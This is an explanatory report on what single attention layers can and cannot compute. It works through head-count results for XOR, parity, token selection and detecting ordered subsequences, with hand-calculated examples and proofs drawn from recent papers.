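# Can transformers detect a token pattern across positions? What attention layers can and cannot compute

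## Attention layers and the kinds of pattern they might detect

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens, such as letters or pieces of words. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and essentially all large language models now use some version of it. Each position in the sequence holds a vector of numbers. Information passes between positions only through attention, which gives each position a weighted average of vectors from other positions.

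Averages discard information, such as the order of the numbers being averaged. It is therefore not obvious that a network of this kind can tell whether a, b and c occur in that order in a string, possibly with other tokens in between.

Transformers can detect many patterns across positions. Depending on the pattern, they may need more attention heads (the units that do the averaging), more layers, wider vectors or more precise numbers. Van Doornmalen, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026) proved in *Transformer Heads Looking for Order* that a single layer can check that a string of bits has no 1 before a 0 with two heads, but not with one. Other patterns require much more. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023) proved in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* that, for one test on triples of numbers, a single layer needs more heads, or larger vectors inside each head, as the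 input gets longer.

### How an attention layer works

The model first turns each token into a vector. Write zᵢ for the vector at position i. An attention head has three matrices, whose entries come from training, and these turn zᵢ into a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The head then scores every visible position j against position i by taking the dot product of query and key:

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √dₖ

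Here dₖ is the number of coordinates in a key. (Vaswani and colleagues divide by its square root because large scores leave the next step with extremely small gradients, which hampers training.) The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head returns the average of the values under those weights:

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

Both sums run over the visible positions. In a language model, a causal mask makes only position i and earlier positions visible. Software implements this by setting the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. Some theoretical papers use a strict mask, which also hides position i.

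A layer runs several heads side by side, each with its own matrices, and combines their outputs. The original model had six such layers, with eight heads per layer and vectors of 512 coordinates. "Attention Is All You Need" notes that averaging blurs the information from different positions and gives this as a reason for using more than one head.

A small network, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), follows the heads. It applies two linear maps and replaces negative numbers with zero between them. The MLP acts on each position separately, with the same weights everywhere. It can compute many things from the information the heads have brought to a position, but it cannot bring in information from other positions itself. The layer adds the results to the existing vector, which keeps the earlier content available to later layers.

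The attention formula does not use position, so without a mask, reordering the tokens only reorders the outputs in the same way. Transformers therefore usually add a positional encoding, a vector that depends on the position, to each token's own vector. Vaswani and colleagues used sine and cosine waves of different frequencies.

Softmax never gives a visible position a weight of exactly zero. Many proofs replace it with hard attention, an idealization in which only the highest-scoring position or positions receive any weight. Both this choice and the number of bits used to represent each number can change which patterns the model can detect.

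### One head worked out by hand

Take the string b a c a c and a head that responds to the letter a. Let the letters have the vectors a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0, 1, 0) and c = (0, 0, 1), with no positional encoding. Choose the three matrices so that

- the query is 1 at every position;
- the key is ln 3, about 1.1, for an a and 0 for any other letter;
- the value is 1 for an a and 0 for any other letter.

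Queries and keys have a single coordinate here, so √dₖ is 1 and each score equals the key. Since exp(ln 3) = 3 and exp(0) = 1, every a weighs three times as much as any other letter. Under a causal mask the head produces these outputs:

| Position | Token | Exponentials of the visible scores | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | a | 1, 3 | 3/4 |
| 3 | c | 1, 3, 1 | 3/5 |
| 4 | a | 1, 3, 1, 3 | 6/8 = 3/4 |
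| 5 | c | 1, 3, 1, 3, 1 | 6/9 = 2/3 |

The output stays at zero until the first a and is positive from then on, so a string contains an a exactly when the output at the last position exceeds zero. In exact arithmetic this test works at any length, but the output for a single a shrinks as the string grows. A single a among 1,000 letters gives 3/1,002, or about 0.003, and at some length a computer that rounds its numbers will round the output to zero.

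If the keys are zero for every letter, the head gives all visible positions the same weight and returns the fraction of a's, which here is 2/5 at the last position. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) includes this uniform average among its basic recipes for writing algorithms directly into a transformer's weights.

In the strings abc and bac, the head returns 3/5 at the final c, because the same letters are visible with the same weights. The order does affect the output at the b, which is 3/4 in abc, where an a comes first, and 0 in bac, where none does. A second layer can carry that difference to the c.

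### Five kinds of pattern

The patterns that researchers have studied differ in what they require a model to compare. The table gives one example of each kind.

| Pattern | Condition in the example | Holds for | Fails for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | the string contains an a | b c a b | b c b c |
| Subsequence | a, b and c occur in that order, with anything in between | a c b a c | c b a c b |
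| Substring | a, b and c occur in that order with nothing in between | c a b c a | a c b a c |
| Matching tokens | two numbers add up to a multiple of 10 | 3 4 7 9 | 3 4 8 9 |
| Chain of matches | two look-ups, starting from the last token, lead to c | b c a b d a | b d a b c a |

The presence of a symbol is the easiest pattern to detect. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compares seven theories of what transformers can do. The theories disagree on most of the tasks, but all seven class detecting a symbol as easy.

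The rest of this report uses the subsequence a…b…c as its running example. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, Li and Cotterell (2025) write it as a logical formula stating that there is a c, with a b somewhere before it and an a somewhere before that b. Each step of the formula relates one position to an earlier one, so all three never have to be compared at once. This is similar to what a stack of masked attention layers can do.

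Patterns with gaps also matter in ordinary text. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025) defines a subsequence as what remains after deleting zero or more tokens and keeping the rest in order, and it traces some factual errors of language models to such patterns. In one example, a text describes a successful singer who was born in New York and never watched *The Lion King*. The scattered tokens "Lion", "King" and "El" make the model more likely to continue with "ton John", since Elton John wrote music for the film. Elton John was not born in New York, and the faithful continuation would have been "vis Crespo".

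A substring is a subsequence with no gaps. This matters for attention because detecting the substring "ab" requires checking that the b comes immediately after the a, and an average over all earlier positions is not enough to show this.

Matching tokens are defined by a relation between two tokens, whatever the particular symbols are. Sanford and colleagues study a task in which the model must mark every number that has a partner in the input that adds up with it to a multiple of some M. With M = 10 and the input 3 4 7 9, the model should mark the 3 and the 7. Their harder version asks for triples, and here 4, 7 and 9 qualify because they add up to 20.

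In a chain of matches, the result of one look-up determines the next. In the sequence b c a b d a, the last token is a, and the previous a was followed by b. The b before that one was followed by c, so two look-ups lead to c. An induction head, a circuit that researchers found in small trained transformers, performs one such look-up. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes it as finding the previous occurrence of the current token and predicting that the same token will follow it again.

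### Patterns in the weights and patterns in the input

In the running example, the letters a, b and c are known before training, so the weights can assign them particular coordinates. A user might instead supply the pattern with the text, giving three letters and asking whether they occur in that order in what follows. The same weights then have to work for every possible pattern.

Altabaa and colleagues test both situations. In the "sparse" tasks, the answer depends on a few positions that are the same in every example, and the model has to learn which ones from the training data. In the "index" tasks, each input consists of a list and the positions to look up, so the relevant positions change from one input to the next.

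When there are few possible queries, the second situation reduces to the first, because the model can prepare an answer to every query and then select the right one. Altabaa and colleagues do this in some of their constructions. The method quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible queries grows. An alphabet of 26 letters has 17,576 ordered three-letter patterns, and the vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens in the original English–German transformer has about 50 trillion three-token patterns. Beyond a modest number of patterns, the model needs a head that scores tokens by comparing them with one another, which the product of query and key makes possible.

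In an induction head, for example, the pattern comes from the input, because the token to find is the current one. Matching is a mixed case because the weights contain the rule about sums, but each number's partner depends on the number itself.

### One model for every length

A claim that transformers "can compute" a pattern usually means that one model, with a fixed number of layers, heads and coordinates, gives the correct answer on inputs of every length. Some results allow the number of bits used to store each number to grow with the logarithm of the input length. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, compare such a model to a finite automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed number of states that can read strings of any length.

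Without this requirement, the question has a trivial answer. Suppose every input has exactly n bits and the model can be as large as necessary. An input embedding can write each bit into a slot reserved for its position, and a uniform average then copies all the slots to the last position, scaled down by a factor of n. The MLP there receives the entire input and only needs a lookup table. Yang and colleagues show how to build one with 2ᵐ hidden units for any yes-or-no function of m bits, one unit for each possible input. Ten bits take 1,024 units. A hundred bits take about 10³⁰, which no computer could hold, but the construction still proves that a transformer exists for every yes-or-no function of a fixed-length input. Van Doornmalen and colleagues point out that earlier proofs separating one head from two at a fixed input length stop working once the model has an output MLP, because the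 MLP can memorize the function.

Real models have a maximum input length, but Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) argue in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* that unbounded length is still worth studying because the practical maximum keeps growing. Their example was a model with a limit of 128,000 tokens; two years later, Yang and colleagues wrote of sequence lengths in the millions. A more basic reason to study unbounded length is that a model that is correct at every length must contain some general method, whereas a lookup table for strings of length 10 is no help at length 11.

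Researchers still have to decide what may vary with the input length. Positional encodings and precision often do. Letting the weights vary is a stronger assumption, since training would then have to produce a different model for each maximum length, and letting the width grow is stronger still. If a positional encoding can depend on the length without restriction, it could contain the answers even to a question that no computer program can decide. For example, a string of only 1s carries no information except its length, so the encoding could simply include the answer for each length. Kolaitis and Sengupta define "width" as the product of the numbers of heads, coordinates and bits, while most authors use the word for the number of coordinates alone.

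### Constructions, impossibility proofs and learning

Three kinds of claim are easy to confuse. A construction gives weights that make a transformer detect a pattern. An impossibility proof shows that no weights can do so within stated limits, such as one layer and one head. Both concern expressivity, which is what a transformer could compute with some choice of weights. A learnability claim is about whether training on examples finds such weights.

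The usual names for the first two claims vary between papers. Strobl and colleagues call a construction a lower bound, because it shows that transformers can do at least this much, and call a limit on what transformers can do an upper bound. Van Doornmalen and colleagues call their impossibility proof a lower bound, because they are bounding the resources that a task requires.

Neither kind of result can replace the other. If a task falls within the large class of problems that an upper bound allows, the bound does not rule it out, but transformers may still be unable to do it. Theorems showing that a large enough transformer can approximate almost any function are also limited because, as Sanford and colleagues note, they do not directly settle how the required size grows with the length of the input.

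A transformer can learn a task only if some setting of its weights performs it, but training may fail to find such weights even when they exist. One example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. The survey by Strobl and colleagues lists a construction with ordinary softmax attention that computes parity, yet Altabaa and colleagues found that small transformers could not learn it. With 65,536 training examples of eight bits each, the models got between 49.7% and 59.1% of their own training examples right, where guessing would give about 50%. Only 256 strings of eight bits exist, so a lookup table with 256 entries would have been enough, and the obstacle at that length must lie in the training.

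## What a single attention head can combine

The head above returned 6/9 for the string b a c a c. The numerator is 0 + 3 + 0 + 3 + 0 and the denominator is 1 + 3 + 1 + 3 + 1, so each letter adds one term to each sum. Every first-layer head computes a ratio of this kind, which limits how it can combine tokens at different positions.

### A ratio of two sums

Suppose the model gives its answer at a final token that is the same in every input, such as a question mark. The query is then constant. The score of any position depends only on the token there and on the position's number, and so does its value vector. A linear readout multiplies the coordinates of the head's output by fixed weights, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Write rᵢ for the exponential of the score at position i, and uᵢ for the number that the readout's weights produce from the value vector there.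 With index 0 for the question mark itself, the head contributes

(r₀u₀ + r₁u₁ + … + rₙuₙ) / (r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ)

to the readout's total. The terms r₂u₂ and r₂ depend on the token at position 2 and on no other token. Neither sum contains a term that depends on two positions at once.

*The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye, 2026) derives its limits from this form. With several heads, the readout adds up one such ratio per head. The layer also carries forward the question mark's own vector, which is the same for every input and only shifts the threshold. Vectors of any width affect the answer only through the numbers r and u, so limits that follow from the formula hold at any width.

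### Skip-trigrams and competing weights

In a language model, each current token has its own set of scores. This suggests a simple description of what one layer learns as skip-trigrams, patterns in which an earlier token and the current token together make a particular next token more likely. For example, "keep" earlier in the text and "in" as the current token make "mind" more likely, while "keep" and "at" make "bay" more likely.

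Two tables describe each attention head in a one-layer model without an MLP. One lists the attention score for every pair of a current and an earlier token. The other lists how much each earlier token, if it receives attention, raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. Because the second table doesn't depend on the current token, a head that favours both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

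In such a model, a token with a high score reduces the softmax weight on every other token, because its r appears in the denominator of every other token's term. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out the algorithms inside trained networks, have claimed that the model amounts to a set of skip-trigrams, together with bigrams that use only the current token. This would be correct if the attention weights were fixed, because each earlier token would then contribute separately.

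A language with only four strings, ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT, makes the difference visible. The model reads three letters and has to predict the fourth. Any single earlier letter leaves T and F equally likely. Adding contributions from two letters does not help either. Let t(A) be the amount by which an A favours T over F, and define t(B), t(C) and t(D) in the same way. The four strings require

- t(A) + t(C) > 0 and t(B) + t(D) > 0;
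- t(A) + t(D) < 0 and t(B) + t(C) < 0.

Both lines add up to t(A) + t(B) + t(C) + t(D), which cannot be both positive and negative. A contribution from the Q would add the same amount to all four sums, so it would not change this.

Two attention heads solve the task. The first gives B a very high score, C and D a score of zero, and A and Q very low scores. If the string begins with B, nearly all the weight goes to the B, whose value has no effect on the prediction. If the string begins with A, the weight goes to the second letter, and the head makes T more likely for a C and F more likely for a D. The second head reverses the roles of A and B. It has almost no effect on the prediction if the string begins with A, but after a B it makes F more likely for a C and T more likely for a D.

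The first head alone can make the effect of the C depend on the letter before it, which skip-trigrams cannot do. It favours T by, say, 1 for AC, disfavours it by 1 for AD, and has no effect for BC and BD. A language model could use the same method to restrict a head to certain kinds of text. A head that suggests related nouns in news articles might give very high attention scores to Python keywords and copy nothing from them, which would switch it off in program code. Its skip-trigrams would still appear in the two tables, and a reader who looked up only those entries would expect them to operate in code too.

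### Exclusive or

The four-string task is a version of exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two bits is 1. Viswanathan (2026), in *How many attention heads do you need to do XOR?*, works out how many heads a model needs to compute XOR itself. The model reads two bits and an equals sign, and a linear readout at the equals sign gives the answer.

One head is enough to compute OR or AND. If it weights the three positions equally and assigns value 1 to a bit that is 1 and value 0 to everything else, its output is 0, 1/3 or 2/3, depending on the number of 1s. A threshold of 1/6 gives OR and a threshold of 1/2 gives AND. For XOR, the readout would have to accept only 1/3, which a single threshold cannot do.

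Other scores and values do not help. Take the readout's total, subtract the threshold and multiply by the head's denominator. The denominator is positive, so the sign stays the same. What remains has one part for each position:

G(x₁, x₂) = g₀ + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂)

It follows that G(0,0) + G(1,1) = G(0,1) + G(1,0), because each side contains g₀ twice and each of g₁(0), g₁(1), g₂(0) and g₂(1) once. But XOR requires both terms on the right to be positive and both terms on the left to be zero or negative, so the two sides cannot be equal.

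Hsu and Xu (2026) describe the obstacle geometrically in *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*. Without positional encodings, the inputs 01 and 10 produce the same output vector, which lies on the straight line between the vectors for 00 and 11. No flat boundary can therefore separate it from both of them.

With two heads, one can respond to 0s and the other to 1s. Suppose that each head gives its own bit weight 3 and value 1, and gives the other bit and the equals sign weight 1 and value 0. (These are rounder numbers than Viswanathan's, but the construction is the same.)

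| Input | Head for 0s | Head for 1s | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 6/7 | 0 | 0.86 |
| 01 | 3/5 | 3/5 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 3/5 | 3/5 | 1.20 |
| 11 | 0 | 6/7 | 0.86 |

A threshold of 1 separates the mixed inputs from the others. The construction relies on the attention weights in each head having a fixed sum. The first 0 raises its head's output by 3/5, but a second 0 adds only 9/35 because it shares the weight with the first.

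A second head can also reduce the width needed for tasks that one head could manage. For two bits, AND is the minimum and OR is the maximum, and Hsu and Xu extend this pair of tasks to lists of n whole numbers between 1 and M. A single head can support a linear readout of the minimum with about 8 ln M coordinates by giving smaller numbers much larger weights, and another head can do the same for the maximum. If one head has to serve both readouts, the number of coordinates times roughly the number of bits in each must be at least about the smaller of √M and n/2. When the weights rise with the numbers, larger numbers outweigh the minimum, and when they fall, smaller numbers outweigh the maximum. Making the weights rise and fall irregularly doesn't avoid both problems, because by a theorem of Erdős and Szekeres, any list of M different weights contains about √M that steadily rise or steadily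 fall.

### Selecting one of two tokens

The same obstacle appears in a task that looks like simple copying. *Two (Narrow) Heads Are Better Than (An Arbitrarily Wide) One* (Tesfaye, Kujawa and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Endpoint Selection Problem, in which the model receives a pair of tokens, a selector that is 1 or 2, and a fixed query token. The model must return the first token of the pair if the selector is 1 and the second if it is 2.

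Suppose both orders, (a, b) and (b, a), can occur. Compare the scores of the answers a and b, again multiplied by the head's denominator. The pair contributes P(ab) or P(ba) to the difference, with the constant part from the query token included, and the selector contributes S(1) or S(2). Correct answers require

- P(ab) + S(1) > 0 and P(ba) + S(2) > 0, where the answer is a;
- P(ab) + S(2) < 0 and P(ba) + S(1) < 0, where the answer is b.

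The two lines again have equal totals, so one head fails. The selector and the order of the pair act as two bits, and the answer is their XOR.

Tesfaye and colleagues treat the permitted pairs as arrows in a directed graph. They prove that one head fails whenever the arrows contain a cycle, such as a→b, b→c, c→a, regardless of vector width or numerical precision. One head succeeds when there are no cycles, because the tokens can then be ranked so that every arrow points from a lower to a higher rank. Selector 1 only needs to favour low ranks and selector 2 high ranks, so the head doesn't need to use the order of the pair.

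If a graph has m arrows and the largest set of them without a cycle has m′ arrows, the best possible one-head model has an error rate of 1/2 − m′/(2m). When every ordered pair of different tokens is allowed, m′ is half of m, so one head can be right at most 75% of the time. The best one-head models that Tesfaye and colleagues trained on such graphs reached about 65% to 72% accuracy, and their two-head models reached 100%.

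In the two-head construction, one head favours position 1 and the other position 2. Each selector has a very low score in the head for the position it selects and an ordinary score in the other head, so it takes weight away from the tokens only in the other head. If the selector is 2, the second token receives a total weight of about 0.75 over the two heads and the first about 0.69. Five coordinates are enough for any number of tokens if the bits per coordinate grow with the logarithm of that number.

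The impossibility result requires a fixed query. As Hsu and Xu point out, it does not apply if the model answers at the selector's own position. The selector then determines the query, and a single head can attend to position 1 or position 2 accordingly.

### One more bit for each head

XOR is the two-bit case of parity, and Rajaraman and colleagues prove that k heads can compute the parity of k bits but not of k + 1 bits. The impossibility holds for any width and any precision, even if each token has a separate vector at each position.

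Let Δ be the score for "even" minus the score for "odd". The model answers "even" when the scores tie, so a correct model has Δ < 0 when the number of 1s is odd and Δ ≥ 0 when it is even.

Start with one head and two bits. Here Δ = s/d, where both s and d are sums of the kind described above and d is positive. Multiplying by d leaves

F(x₁, x₂) = s₀ + s₁(x₁) + s₂(x₂)

which has the same sign as Δ. Now add up the four values of F, with a plus sign for even inputs and a minus sign for odd ones:

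F(0,0) − F(0,1) − F(1,0) + F(1,1)

A correct model would make this sum positive. But as in the XOR argument, every part appears equally often with each sign, so the sum is zero.

With two heads and three bits, Δ = s/d + s′/d′. Multiplying by both denominators gives F = s·d′ + s′·d. Each term in the expansion of F is a product of two factors that each depend on at most one bit, so it omits at least one of the three bits. For example, s₁(x₁)·d′₃(x₃) does not involve x₂. The eight inputs form four pairs that differ only in x₂, and this term has the same value for both inputs in a pair. One input has even parity and the other odd, so the two values cancel in the alternating sum. Every other term cancels in the same way, with the inputs paired by a bit it omits.

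For k heads, clearing the denominators produces terms with k factors, one from a numerator and one from each of the other k − 1 denominators. Each term can therefore involve at most k bits. With k + 1 bits in the input, every term is missing at least one, so the alternating sum is zero, but a correct model would make it positive. With only k bits, a term can contain all of them and the argument no longer applies.

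The matching construction shows that k heads are in fact enough for k bits. Let c be the number of 1s. In head j, a 0 has weight j/k and a 1 has weight 1 + j/k, while the query token's own weight is negligible. The denominator is then exactly c + j. Suitable values make the numerator any chosen linear function of c, so the k heads together can produce

Δ(c) = (−1)ᵏ · (c − 1/2)(c − 3/2)…(c − k + 1/2) / ((c + 1)(c + 2)…(c + k))

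The denominator is positive, and the numerator changes sign once between each whole number from 0 to k and the next. For two bits the formula splits into

Δ(c) = (1/2 + 3.75/(c + 1)) + (1/2 − 8.75/(c + 2))

with one bracket for each head. It equals 0.375 for no 1s, about −0.042 for one and about 0.063 for two, so the sign is correct each time.

This construction needs rapidly increasing precision. For ten bits, some heads contribute hundreds of thousands to a sum that can be as small as 3 × 10⁻⁸. The impossibility proof does not depend on rounding, so no amount of precision makes up for a missing head. Extra width also has limited use. Rajaraman and colleagues show that if k heads can compute a yes-or-no function at any width, they can compute it with 2k + 1 coordinates.

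Hsu and Xu had found the same threshold a month earlier for heads without positional encodings. In both versions, the required number of heads grows with string length, so no single attention layer with a linear readout and a fixed number of heads can compute parity at every length.

The alternating sum works for any task into which parity can be encoded, provided that each position depends on at most one bit and the query stays fixed. If the selector in the Endpoint Selection Problem is the parity of k bits, the task requires exactly k + 1 heads. Chains of look-ups, or multi-hop induction, can also encode parity. For two bits, write the string

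a x₀ b (1 − x₀) ? y ?

where y is a if x₁ = 0 and b if x₁ = 1. The last question mark leads to the token after the earlier one, which is y. The earlier occurrence of y leads to x₀ if y is a, and to 1 − x₀ if y is b. Two look-ups thus return the XOR of x₀ and x₁, and one head cannot perform them, as Tesfaye and colleagues had already proved by a different reduction. A longer string of the same kind rules out k + 1 look-ups with k heads. The known one-layer constructions use exponentially many heads in the number of look-ups, so the true requirement may be much higher.

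### Arbitrary functions of n bits

Computing the parity of n bits needs only n heads. Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that 2ⁿ heads are enough for any yes-or-no function of n bits.

Any such function can be written as a sum of products of bits with whole-number coefficients. XOR, for example, is x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. There are 2ⁿ possible products, one for each set of bits, and one head can test whether all the bits in a given set are 1. Within the set, the head gives every 0 a weight of 1 and every 1 a tiny weight. It gives the query token a weight between those two, and bits outside the set even less than a 1 in the set. Only the query token has a nonzero value. For the product x₁x₂, the weights could be 1 for a 0, 0.000045 for a 1 and 0.0067 for the query token. If both bits are 1, the query token receives 98.7% of the attention. A single 0 reduces its share to less than 1%. The readout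 then multiplies each head's output by the coefficient of its product and adds the results.

Almost all yes-or-no functions of n bits require on the order of 2ⁿ/n² heads or more. A model with k heads depends on only about 4kn numbers of the types r and u, and its answer on each of the 2ⁿ inputs is the sign of a polynomial in these numbers, of degree at most k + 1. By Warren's theorem, such polynomials can produce at most 2^(ckn²) combinations of signs, where c is a constant. There are 2^(2ⁿ) functions, so computing more than a tiny fraction of them requires kn² to be at least on the order of 2ⁿ. The proof does not identify any function that needs this many heads, and finding a natural example remains an open problem. It is also unknown whether some function that needs only a few layers, with a moderate number of heads in each, would require exponentially many heads in a single layer.

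### The missing MLP

All the impossibility results in this section concern attention followed by a linear readout, without the MLP of a real transformer layer. Viswanathan notes that an MLP could supply the missing nonlinearity, so that one head would be enough for XOR. The equal-weight head above returns c/3, where c is the number of 1s. An MLP with two hidden units can then compute

max(0, c) − 2·max(0, c − 1)

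which is 0, 1 and 0 for c = 0, 1 and 2. With n hidden units, the same zigzag gives the parity of n bits from a single head.

Hsu and Xu quantify this trade-off for readouts that compare a polynomial with zero. Such a model can compute the parity of n bits exactly when the number of heads times the degree of the polynomial is at least n. For twelve bits, it can use twelve heads with a linear readout, three heads with a polynomial of degree four, or one head with a polynomial of degree twelve.

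In these constructions, the processing after attention grows with the input. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga proved, as Rajaraman and colleagues report, that no fixed one-layer softmax transformer can compute parity at every input length, even with an MLP. Their result does not give an exact number of heads, and the alternating sum cannot give one for a layer with an MLP, because it requires a linear readout.

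## Testing order with one layer

Unlike parity, which depends only on how many 1s a string contains, order depends on where the tokens are. The number of heads needed to test order depends on the position where the model must answer.

### Reading the answer at the b

Suppose the model has to decide at each b whether an a came earlier. One head is enough for this. In the first worked example, the head's output at a position, which we can call h, is positive if an a is visible there and zero otherwise. The position's own vector also has a coordinate t that is 1 for a b and 0 for any other letter. One hidden unit of the MLP can combine the two:

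max(0, h + t − 1)

At each b, the result is h, which is positive exactly when an a came earlier. At any other letter, the result is zero because h is at most 1.

This works because the causal mask hides everything after the b. Any visible a must come before it, so the head only has to detect that an a is present.

Sun and colleagues state a general version of this as a lemma. For any pair of tokens, one layer can produce a vector that represents the pair if the two occur in that order, and zero if they don't. Their construction uses two heads. In their layer, the MLP receives only the heads' outputs, not the position's own vector, so the current token's identity also has to reach it through a head.

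### Reading the answer at the end

A model that classifies whole strings gives a single answer, usually at the last position. Every letter is visible from that position, so the mask no longer separates the letters before the b from those after it. The model has to compare positions instead, and it can use the fact that a string contains the subsequence a…b exactly when its first a comes before its last b.

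Van Doornmalen and colleagues study this test on strings of bits. They call a string ordered if all its 0s come before all its 1s. Any other string contains the subsequence 1…0, meaning a 1 somewhere before a 0. Checking order is therefore the same test as detecting 1…0, with "yes" and "no" swapped. The MLP can swap them, so both versions need the same number of heads.

In the two-head construction, the vector at position i contains the number i, its square i² and the bit xᵢ. The query comes from the last position, n, and so has access to both n and n². The heads give position i the scores

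- i·n − xᵢ·n² in the first head;
- xᵢ·n² − i·n in the second.

Both scores are dot products, since each term multiplies a number from the query by a number from the key. In the first head, every 0 scores at least n and every 1 scores zero or less. Later 0s score higher than earlier ones, so the last 0 scores highest. In the second head, the first 1 scores highest. In both heads, the highest score exceeds the next by at least n, so the softmax puts nearly all the weight on one position. The value is the position number, so the first head returns approximately the position of the last 0, and the second returns approximately the position of the first 1.

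For the string 0 0 1 0 1, n is 5 and the calculation looks like this:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| Score in the first head | 5 | 10 | −10 | 20 | 0 | 3.9999 |
| Score in the second head | −5 | −10 | 10 | −20 | 0 | 3.0001 |

The last 0 is at position 4 and the first 1 is at position 3, so the string contains 1…0. For the ordered string 0 0 0 1 1, the outputs are 2.993 and 4.007. In an ordered string with both bits, the first 1 comes immediately after the last 0, so the MLP checks whether the second output exceeds the first by 1, with a tolerance of 0.2.

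Strings with only one kind of bit need separate treatment. The first head returns about 5 and the second about 1 for 00000 and 11111, but also for the unordered string 10110. To tell these cases apart, each head also returns the bit at the position it selects. The two bits match in a constant string and differ in a string that starts with 1 and ends with 0.

The method also works when the string contains other letters. To find the last b, a head can score position i as i·n and add n² if the letter is a b. To find the first a, another head can use −i·n and add n² if the letter is an a. Because the string may have no a or no b, each head also returns a coordinate that shows whether it selected the right letter.

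### Why one head is not enough

With a linear readout in place of the MLP, a single head already fails on strings of three bits. Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*, prove that one head with a linear readout computes exactly the linear threshold functions. Such a function gives every bit a fixed weight and answers "yes" when the total weight of the 1s exceeds a threshold. (A language model derived their main theorems, and the proof checker Lean verified them.)

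No linear threshold function can test whether a string is ordered. The strings 000 and 111 are ordered, while 010 and 101 are not. Each pair contains exactly one 1 at every position, so the two pairs have the same total weight, whatever the weights are. A threshold that separated ordered strings from unordered ones would require the totals to differ.

Two heads with a linear readout amount to a polynomial condition of degree two once the denominators are cleared. Order does have a condition of this degree. The sum

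x₁(1 − x₂) + x₂(1 − x₃) + … + xₙ₋₁(1 − xₙ)

counts the places where a 0 directly follows a 1, and it is positive exactly when the string is unordered. The existence of such a polynomial does not prove that two heads are enough, because Viswanathan and colleagues also found a function of ten bits that has a polynomial of degree two but needs at least three heads.

Two heads are enough to test order, with a small change to the construction above. The string now ends with a question mark, which the first head attends to if there is no 0 and the second head attends to if there is no 1. Its value is 0 in the first head and n + 1 in the second. With large enough scores, the first head's output minus the second's is close to −1 for every ordered string, including the constant ones, and close to 1 or greater for every unordered string, so the readout can use the sign alone.

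Impossibility is harder to prove for a model with an MLP because, at any given length, one head and a large enough MLP can compute any function of the string, as the lookup table showed. Van Doornmalen and colleagues therefore fix the size of the whole model, apart from the input embedding, and let the strings grow.

The proof uses the fact that, for a given last bit, all coordinates of a single head's output are ratios of weighted sums of the bits with the same denominator. The MLP has a fixed number of units, each returning either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs. The model's answer therefore depends only on which of a fixed number C of linear inequalities in the head's output hold. Multiplying them by the shared denominator gives linear inequalities in the bits. Two heads would have different denominators, and multiplying by both would produce products of bits.

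There are n + 1 ordered strings of length n, but C inequalities allow at most 2ᶜ combinations of true and false. If n is large, many ordered strings must share a combination, and no unordered string may have it. These ordered strings differ only in where the 1s begin. In each of them, the bits between one starting point and the next are all equal, so the proof treats each such block as one bit. This gives a shorter version of the original problem, in which C inequalities hold for every ordered string and at least one of them fails for every unordered string. The shorter strings become arbitrarily long as n grows.

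If we assign each unordered string one inequality that it violates, 00101 and 01011 cannot receive the same one. Adding these two strings position by position gives 0 1 1 1 2, and so does adding the ordered strings 00001 and 01111, so any weighted sum of the bits has the same total for both pairs. The ordered strings satisfy every assigned inequality, so the two unordered strings cannot both violate the same one.

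The bits in 00101 change after positions 2, 3 and 4, and those in 01011 change after positions 1, 2 and 3. The same addition works for any two strings that start with 0 and change three times, as long as the last two changes of one are the first two changes of the other. Each such string corresponds to the set of three positions after which it changes, and the inequality assigned to the string labels that set.

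Ramsey's theorem says that if we label every set of three numbers from 1 to N using at most C labels, and N is large enough, there are four numbers i < j < k < l whose three-element subsets all have the same label. The strings that change after i, j, k and after j, k, l would then violate the same inequality, which is impossible, so no fixed C works for every length. Van Doornmalen and colleagues credit a conversation with a language model for the idea of using Ramsey's theorem.

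The result holds for exact arithmetic and for any input embedding, even one that changes with the string's length. It does not give a practical length at which a particular one-head model must fail. An MLP of ordinary size can produce a very large number of inequalities, and the length the proof requires grows extremely fast with that number.

### A task for every number of heads

According to van Doornmalen and colleagues, Steifer and Naskręcki (2026) extended the separation to any number of heads. For every k from 2 upwards, they found a task that one layer with an MLP can perform with k heads but not with k − 1. The task is to check whether the number of 1s in the first half of a string is at least the number in the second half raised to the power k. For k = 3, two 1s in the second half require at least eight in the first. The exponent matches the degree of the polynomials in the bits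 that result from clearing k denominators.

The construction by van Doornmalen and colleagues gives every combination of token and position its own vector, whereas the two-head construction for order adds a positional encoding to a token vector. They describe finding such a separation with an additive embedding as an open problem for three or more heads.

### Three symbols

Two heads can locate the first a and the last c of a string, but detecting a…b…c also requires checking whether a b lies between them. The heads in a layer run in parallel, so where one head attends cannot depend on the positions the others have located. With one layer at ordinary precision, no fixed number of heads of fixed width can detect a…b…c at every string length if the answer has to appear at the end.

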